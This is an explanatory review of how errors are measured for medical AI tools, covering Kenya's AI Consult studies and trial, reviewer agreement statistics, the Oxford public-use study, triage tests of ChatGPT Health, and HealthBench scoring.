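Penda's clinics can test for malaria, streptococcus and HIV, count blood cells, examine urine and do an ultrasound. Bacterial cultures cost more, and they take longer than the visit. X-rays are hard to get, and CT and MRI scans are not available. Patients often skip even a simple test because of the price. Many of the illnesses are also short. A sore throat usually clears up whether or not the diagnosis was right, so recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

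Penda phones patients eight days after their visit, but fewer than four in ten answered during the study, and their answers can be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Patients who a reviewer judged had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 percent), presumably because they had got the medicine they came for.

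Michigan Public (2026) reports a rare case in which a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. Such cases can't be used to estimate an error rate because officers refer only patients they already suspect of having something serious, which creates the same verification bias as in breast screening.

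### What the physicians rated

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the officers at each clinic, choosing them by a method equivalent to drawing lots. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know that the study concerned an AI assistant or which officers had it. OpenAI chose the physicians, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

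The physicians gave each visit four scores from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two scores rate the process, covering how thorough the history and examination were and whether the officer ordered the right tests. The third rates the label, meaning the diagnosis, and the fourth rates the treatment. The main results cover the period from 1 March, when Penda began coaching officers to use the assistant. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

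| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **History and examination** | 28% | 19% | 8.8 points | 32% |
| **Investigations** | 35% | 31% | 3.6 points | 10% |
| **Diagnosis** | 35% | 29% | 5.5 points | 16% |
| **Treatment** | 57% | 49% | 7.2 points | 13% |

The diagnosis score measures how well the label fits the written findings, not whether the label is true, so a weak process lowers the score. In one example from the physicians' instructions, an officer diagnosed a urinary infection in a woman with vaginal discomfort after a miscarriage. The diagnosis gets the lowest score because the notes mention no urinary symptoms and the officer ordered no urine test, though she may still have had the infection. In another example, a diagnosis of painful periods loses a point only because the notes contain too little about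 the pain.

The physicians did not know how the patients fared, so hindsight bias could not affect their ratings, and they came close to being the blinded panel that McNutt and colleagues wanted. But "diagnostic error" in these ratings means something like "a diagnosis that the notes don't support", and Graber's definition would count a different set of cases.

The physicians also ticked specific faults from a list. They ticked "primary diagnosis is likely incorrect", the fault closest to a label failure, for 26.5 percent of visits without AI Consult and 23.2 percent with it. That is a reduction of 3.3 points, compared with 5.5 for the score as a whole. The share of visits that lacked a relevant second diagnosis, as the vomiting child's first record did, was nearly the same without AI Consult (26.7 percent) and with it (27.0 percent).

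### How often two physicians agreed

If physicians often disagree about which visits contain an error, an "error" may be little more than one physician's opinion. Counting how often two physicians agree is misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 visits.

| | Second finds an error | Second finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First finds an error** | 14 | 16 | 30 |
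| **First finds none** | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 68 visits, which sounds respectable. But if each had picked 30 visits at random, they would have agreed on about 58: both would have picked 9 (0.3 × 0.3) and neither would have picked 49 (0.7 × 0.7). Kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.24

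Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the Kenyan visits, after training, office hours and a set of model answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.26 for errors in history-taking, 0.29 for investigations, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. This is about the same as the agreement between the imaginary reviewers.

The table also shows what such a kappa means for a single patient. The second reviewer finds an error in 47 percent of the cases where the first found one (14 of 30), and in 23 percent of the cases where the first found none (16 of 70). One physician's finding of an error is some evidence that a colleague would find one too, but the colleague would disagree slightly more often than not. One such rating is therefore not enough to justify telling an officer that a particular diagnosis was wrong.

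The comparison between the two groups of officers is more reliable. Random disagreement among the physicians affects both groups alike and averages out over many visits, and it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in diagnostic errors runs from 7 to 24 percent. But averaging can't remove the effect of a preference the physicians share if one group's notes satisfy it more often.

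### The English study and its higher kappa

Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, seem to have achieved much better agreement between reviewers. Pairs of experienced general practitioners (GPs) reviewed 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices, looking for missed opportunities as Singh defines them. The pairs agreed that 89 consultations, or 4.3 percent, contained one. The reported kappa is 0.63.

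That figure answers an easier question. The reviewers sorted consultations into three groups: no new diagnosis, a new and accurate diagnosis, and a missed opportunity. Nearly half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis, and the reviewers often agreed about those. On missed opportunities they did not. Working independently on 2,064 consultations (seven later dropped out by accident), the first reviewer flagged 136 and the second 106, but only 35 were the same. Neither flagged the other 1,857, so they agreed on 91.7 percent. Chance alone would have produced 89.0 percent, because missed opportunities are rare and two people who seldom flag anything will nearly always agree. For the yes-or-no question,

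kappa = (0.917 − 0.890) / (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.25

The English GPs were therefore about as consistent as the physicians who rated the Kenyan visits, even though they could read at least nine months of each patient's later records. The final 4.3 percent comes from a second step, in which each pair discussed every consultation that either GP had flagged. After discussion, at least one GP still saw a missed opportunity in 105 consultations, and both did in 89 of them. Discussion can correct oversights, but the two GPs' judgments are then no longer independent, and one GP was in every pair.

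Most of the gap between the English error rate of 4.3 percent and the Kenyan rate of 35 percent could come from how each study classified diagnoses with little support in the notes, so the gap doesn't show that Kenyan officers make eight times as many diagnostic errors. The English reviewers could record a diagnosis as accurate even if the notes contained little or no evidence for it, whereas an unsupported diagnosis counts as an error on the Kenyan form. After discussion, the first English reviewer still recorded such diagnoses as accurate in 599 consultations, and the second did so in 190. If those had counted as errors, the English rate would have been 34 percent according to the first reviewer and 14 percent according to the second. In addition, about 42 percent of the English consultations contained nothing new to diagnose, and the original error rate among the rest was 7.4 percent.

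### Better care or better notes

Thin notes are also the main reason to doubt the comparison within Kenya. AI Consult comments on what the officer has written, so officers who had it wrote more. By the end of the study, their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer may ask how long a cough has lasted but not write down the answer until an alert prompts them to. The alert then raises the history score without changing the patient's care, and it may also make the diagnosis look better supported.

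A study of an earlier version of AI Consult gives a hint of how much this could matter. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024. The doctors found a safety concern in 14 percent of the officers' high-quality first notes and in 63 percent of the totally inadequate ones. Officers who write poor notes may also give poor care, or the doctors may have assumed that care missing from the notes wasn't given.

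Korom and colleagues did not tell the physicians which group each visit came from, and told them to expect short notes in a busy clinic. The reduction in diagnostic errors stayed at about 17 percent after they adjusted for the clinic, the patient's age and sex, and how the patient paid. But they did not adjust for the length of the note, and blinding doesn't help if the notes themselves differ. They also found fewer treatment errors in the AI group among visits of equal length, but those ratings came from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did, with 21.5 percent fewer treatment errors rather than 12.7 percent. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the officers had been writing notes to get a language model's approval, which may have led GPT-4.1 to rate those notes more favorably.

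Other results are harder to attribute to fuller notes. The physicians objected to the choice of drugs in 59.4 percent of visits without the assistant and 52.3 percent with it, and found important tests missing in 36.5 percent without it and 32.9 percent with it. The record lists drugs and tests even when the officer writes little. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, so officers may have spent some of the extra time on care as well as typing. These results aren't conclusive, because a fuller note can still make the same prescription look more reasonable. "Secret shoppers" like those in the studies Graber describes would give stronger evidence, because they could also report questions the officer asked but didn't write down.

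### The randomised trial

A trial followed at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which reports counted as treatment failure without knowing which group each patient was in. Only 90 patients were lost to follow-up.

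Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but the 95 percent confidence interval was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, and another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the assistant's patients were concentrated, the raw comparison is biased against the assistant. Neither result shows a clear effect, and neither does the earlier study, in which 3.8 percent of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better with AI Consult, compared with 4.3 percent without it.

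As before, reviewers favored the group with the assistant: in the 2,000 visits that the family physicians rated, the odds of a better score for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. Officers in this trial could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o's writing may explain some of the difference in ratings. The trial also counted diagnoses of high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in children, which depend largely on a measurement, and found no clear difference between the groups in either.

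It is tempting to read the trial as proof that the ratings were hollow, but a rough calculation shows that both results can be right. Suppose 35 percent of visits contain a diagnostic error by the physicians' standard and 2 percent end in treatment failure. Even if an error lay behind every failure, only about 6 percent of errors would lead to one. Preventing errors in 5.5 percent of visits would then prevent at most

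0.055 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003

or about three failures per 1,000 patients, assuming that the errors prevented were no more dangerous than the rest. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. It could not have reliably detected a fall of three. The same calculation suggests that most of the rated errors did no harm that a patient would notice within two weeks.

Deaths and hospital admissions, the outcomes that need the least judgement, were too rare to compare. They occurred in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

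### Errors of the assistant and errors of the pair

The ratings so far apply to the final record, which is the joint work of officer and assistant. Judging the assistant separately requires looking at its advice. Penda's software made this possible by running AI Consult silently for the officers who didn't have it and storing the alerts they would have seen.

In the trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 42 unsafe or inappropriate, and 40 in between. The rate of false alarms was low compared with the sepsis models, but a review of red alerts can't identify warnings the assistant failed to give.

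The earlier study offers a comparison for those. Its physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of the visits in which the assistant's last response to the diagnosis was red, and in 21 percent of those in which it was green. In the worked example above, the second reviewer found errors in 47 percent of the visits that the first had faulted and 23 percent of those that the first had cleared. The assistant's red and green therefore predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician's verdict would have. (The comparison slightly favors the assistant, because it could answer yellow when in doubt.) Some of the 21 percent must be noise in the ratings rather than missed warnings. Staff reports of safety incidents describe three clearer misses, in which the assistant failed to steer the officer away from a mistake. The mistakes included a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy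 and a positive stomach infection test that the officer had overlooked.

The officer and the assistant can also fail as a pair when the assistant is right. In the first month of the earlier study, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent. The trial added no such incentives. Officers in the trial followed 195 of the 1,000 red alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the physicians thought the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Officers must have followed the advice at least partly in at least 484 of those cases, so partial compliance seems to have been the most common failing.

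The review of the 2024 visits compared the advice with the final record and counted the visits with each result. Officers had to press a button to consult that version. The first three rows cover visits in which the officer's first note already contained a risk to the patient. The third row is calculated from the published totals.

| Assistant's advice | What the officer did | Visits |
|---|---|---|
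| **Helpful** | Removed or reduced the risk | 118 |
| **Helpful** | Kept the risky plan | 362 |
| **No helpful advice** | Kept the risky plan | 58 |
| **Harmful** | Final record at least partly reflected it | 67 |
| **Harmful** | Did not act on it | 48 |

The largest group of failures by far is good advice that the officer ignored. Agweyu and colleagues are more worried that, by their count, officers adopted 58 percent of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22 percent of the helpful advice. The two percentages measure adoption differently, however. Harmful advice counted as adopted if any of it appeared in the final record, while helpful advice counted only if it reduced a risk. An audit of the 37 most serious cases also found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. An officer who then changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful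 advice. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases, and follow-up found no patient injured by the advice.

During the 2025 study, staff reported two cases in which the patient died. AI Consult had produced red alerts in both. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the group without AI Consult, so the alerts were stored and nobody saw them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. That officer had AI Consult, which recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. But alerts did not always appear on the screen at that stage, and Penda did not yet log whether officers had acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the officer ignored a correct warning or never received it.

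## Advice to the public: judging answers that contain no diagnosis

The physicians who rated the Kenyan visits could rate a diagnosis because the clinical officer had to record one. A chatbot advising a member of the public may never give one. It may tell someone with a swollen calf to see a doctor today, ask whether they are breathless, or explain what a blood test result means. Such advice is now very common. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

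When an answer contains no diagnosis to score, an evaluator can still check what the user concluded from the conversation, whether the advice had the right urgency, and whether it included what physicians think a good answer should.

### What people took from the conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The conditions a participant named counted as correct if any of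 them appeared on these four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
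|---|---|---|
| **Models given the whole scenario** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **Models talking with participants** | 66 to 73% | |
| **Participants using a model** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| **Control group** | a little under half | no significant difference from participants using a model |

(The control group's share in the first column is calculated from the published odds ratio of 1.76.)

Participants left out much of the information the model could have used. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

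More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 percent of participants' answers included one. In at least about a third of conversations, then, the participant's answer left out a relevant condition that the model had named. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

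An evaluator who searched the transcripts for a correct label would count those conversations as successes. Under the National Academies definition they are errors, because the definition requires communicating the explanation to the patient, and these participants ended the conversation without knowing it. The conversations in which the key symptom never came up are a different failure, closer to a doctor taking a poor history.

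The drop from 94.9 percent probably overstates the damage, because a single matching condition was enough, which favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They also weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache may read the answer more carefully than someone paid £2.25 to take a survey. The models date from 2024. Even with the whole scenario, they chose the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time, so they often had no correct judgment of urgency that could be lost in the conversation.

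Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients, though cheaper to test with, were a poor substitute for people. When another language model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

### Urgency without a diagnosis

A man with crushing chest pain should go to an emergency department before anyone knows whether he is having a heart attack. That judgement depends on how likely a dangerous cause is and how much harm waiting would do. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous cause, *H* the harm from waiting if there is one, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary visit, he should go now when

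*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose waiting with a dangerous illness is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The threshold is then 1 percent. If 100 people have symptoms that carry a 5 percent risk, all of them should go, although 95 will turn out to have nothing dangerous. An evaluator who used their final diagnoses would count those 95 referrals as over-triage, meaning advice to seek more urgent care than necessary. But the advice was right for all 100. (Under-triage is the opposite mistake.)

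Urgency therefore suits the review that McNutt and colleagues wanted, in which reviewers judge a decision without knowing the outcome. Someone still has to estimate the probability and weigh the two harms, and clinicians often disagree. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency level as physicians in only 53.1 percent of cases (kappa 0.42).

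### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a group at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The group wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

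Three of the researchers, all physicians, independently set the correct urgency for each vignette using published guidelines. The levels were A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). The physicians' agreement was high (kappa 0.90). They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes, and the main results come from the other half, which had a single right answer.

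ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6 percent), always to level C. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8 percent), mostly by one level and never to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. A reviewer quoted in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that this was too narrow, and that the 960 responses did not really amount to 960 tests because most of the variations hardly affected the advice. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often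 real emergencies would be under-triaged, because the researchers chose the conditions.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the format, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt required the chatbot to answer with one letter from A to D and did not allow it to ask questions first. According to Medical Economics, the company says the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

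Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by running the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, through six other models. They used the original prompt, then rewrote the cases in a patient's words and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. A fourth format kept the original wording but dropped the answer instructions. Two language models converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how often the models sent each emergency to the emergency department.

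| | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ketoacidosis, with results** | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Ketoacidosis, symptoms only** | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Asthma, with results** | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
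| **Asthma, symptoms only** | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(The ranges show where the two judges differed.)

The format clearly matters. In the second row, the free answers typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often recorded this as C. A physician who reviewed two of the free answers to the symptoms-only emergencies thought they were appropriate and safe. Across all 60 cases, about 60 percent of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient would have to check or report.

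But the format can't explain the third row. With the original prompt, all six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time, but ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 responses. In its explanation, it noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, then played it down. This looks like a real weakness of the product at launch, when it ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini.

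In its argument about follow-up questions, OpenAI also assumes that a longer conversation would help. It might, but participants in the Oxford study could talk to the models for as long as they liked, and many still left out symptoms or ignored good suggestions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they withdrew that general claim after the free answers to the Mount Sinai cases scored slightly worse than answers to the original prompt.

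When two answers give conflicting advice on the same relevant facts, at least one is wrong, and people can see this without agreeing on how urgent the case is. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line to patients who described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message included no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. In the Oxford study, two participants used very similar words to describe the same sudden headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain. A model's answer to one recommended emergency care, and its answer to the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

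CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers a later version of the product, Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Tests of newer models have used different cases, so they can't show how much the original failures have diminished. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of 150 responses about breathing problems, including 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence each time, so users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot dangerous answers.

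### How HealthBench scores an answer

Urgency is only one part of good advice. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores whole answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives its size as 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, all written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. In a sample conversation about diabetes in the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, explaining why the patient needs insulin earns 5 points. Negative points are for things an answer should not do, such as giving dangerous advice. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and

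score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

with an average below zero counted as zero.

Suppose a user writes that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The likely cause is a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs. The criteria and the two answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names a clot in the leg as the likely cause** | +8 | Yes | No |
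| **Says to see a doctor today** | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| **Says to call an ambulance if breathless or in chest pain** | +10 | No | Yes |
| **Explains why long flights raise the risk** | +4 | Yes | No |
| **Uses plain language** | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Suggests massaging the calf** | −8 | No | No |
| **Score** | | 22/32 = 69% | 20/32 = 63% |

Answer A scores higher because it names the cause and explains it well, although it omits the emergency warning. If the user becomes breathless that night, answer B is more useful. The result also depends on how the physicians word the criteria. If they had added a criterion of −10 points for giving no emergency warning, A would have scored 12/32, or 38 percent.

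OpenAI reported an average of 67.2 percent for GPT-5, but the same average could result from many answers that lack a minor detail, some that lack a vital warning, or both. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the score when an answer misses a safety-critical item, which would fix the problem in the example. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also departs from HealthBench's scoring. It sets a threshold for how many criteria an answer must cover instead of letting strengths offset weaknesses.

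HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, when OpenAI launched a chatbot for clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark as 525 cases in which the model must write the next reply to a clinician. The score is adjusted for length because a longer answer can meet more criteria just by covering more ground. At least three physicians adjudicate each example, according to slides by Onyeije (2026), a physician. The new benchmark is therefore checked more carefully, but it tests advice to professionals, who are more likely than the public to notice a missing warning.

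OpenAI also asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then rated these answers alongside those of GPT-5.5 Instant and preferred the model's, which missed fewer warning signs. This is some evidence of progress, though OpenAI ran the test on its own product. Neither this test nor the two benchmarks measure what users do after reading an answer, which is where the Oxford participants did so poorly.

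### How far physicians agree about the answers

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of all cases and in 25.8 percent of those about emergency referrals. They said "met" 77 percent of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, somewhat higher than the figures for the Kenyan visits.

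These physicians applied 34 criteria that several physicians had already approved. Their disagreements concern whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criterion is medically right. Most of the 48,562 criteria each apply to a single conversation, and this analysis doesn't show whether a second physician would have written the same ones.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed in only 13.4 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain, and in 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. So the details that users leave out make the advice harder to give and to judge, though this effect accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

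The model judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, as measured by macro F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally. Its scores can still be too high or too low overall. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, which also agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect). It gave one model 6.9 points more on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points more on the hardest questions. Many gaps between models are no larger than these differences, so scores are comparable only if the same judge produced them.

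### Whether expert consensus is a reference standard

Most HealthBench criteria concern what a good answer ought to do, and nothing can overturn them the way a biopsy can prove a whole panel of radiologists wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the 34 agreed criteria, and the majority vote put about 70 percent of the components in this group, though agreement between the models was only moderate. For example, if physicians think an answer should ask about other symptoms before giving advice, no later test result will show whether they were right about that particular answer.

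Other criteria contain factual claims that evidence could contradict. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to such evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addresses this by tying every medical claim in its criteria to a passage in a source. But some sources are guidelines, which are themselves experts' summaries of the evidence. A link to a guideline shows only that the criterion describes accepted practice, not that the practice is best for patients.

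Accepted practice can be wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until the age of three. A randomised trial published in 2015 found that giving peanut to high-risk infants early reduced peanut allergy by about 80 percent. In 2005, any physician who followed the guideline would have marked down a chatbot for recommending early peanuts, even though the recommendation was right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to expert opinion as a standard because it makes performance better than the experts' hard to recognise. They want evaluators to use the recorded outcomes of real treatments instead.

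The more accurate a model is, the more weight its disagreements with the consensus deserve. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the consensus is wrong 3 percent of the time, and that the model's errors are independent of the consensus's errors. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will be right in only about 11 percent of its disagreements with the consensus (0.024 out of 0.218). That share rises to 37 percent for a model that is right 95 percent of the time, and to 75 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time. Treating every disagreement as an error therefore does little harm with a weak model, but with a very strong one, most of the answers marked wrong would be correct.

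The evaluator doesn't know the model's true accuracy in advance, so the calculation can't justify trusting any particular departure. The calculation is a reason to record departures separately and check the important ones against trials or patient outcomes. Until then, a chatbot should at least tell the user when its advice differs from what most doctors would say, because a member of the public has no other way to notice.

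Three physicians at Mount Sinai classed the asthma patient as an emergency, but the physician who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. To help settle this, researchers could follow many patients with the same symptoms and count how many deteriorated before they would have seen a doctor. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compared an AI system's urgency ratings with both expert consensus and severity defined by outcomes. Researchers could use outcome data to estimate the probability of danger, but people would still have to judge how many unnecessary visits are worth making to avoid one dangerous delay, and patients may judge that differently from their doctors.
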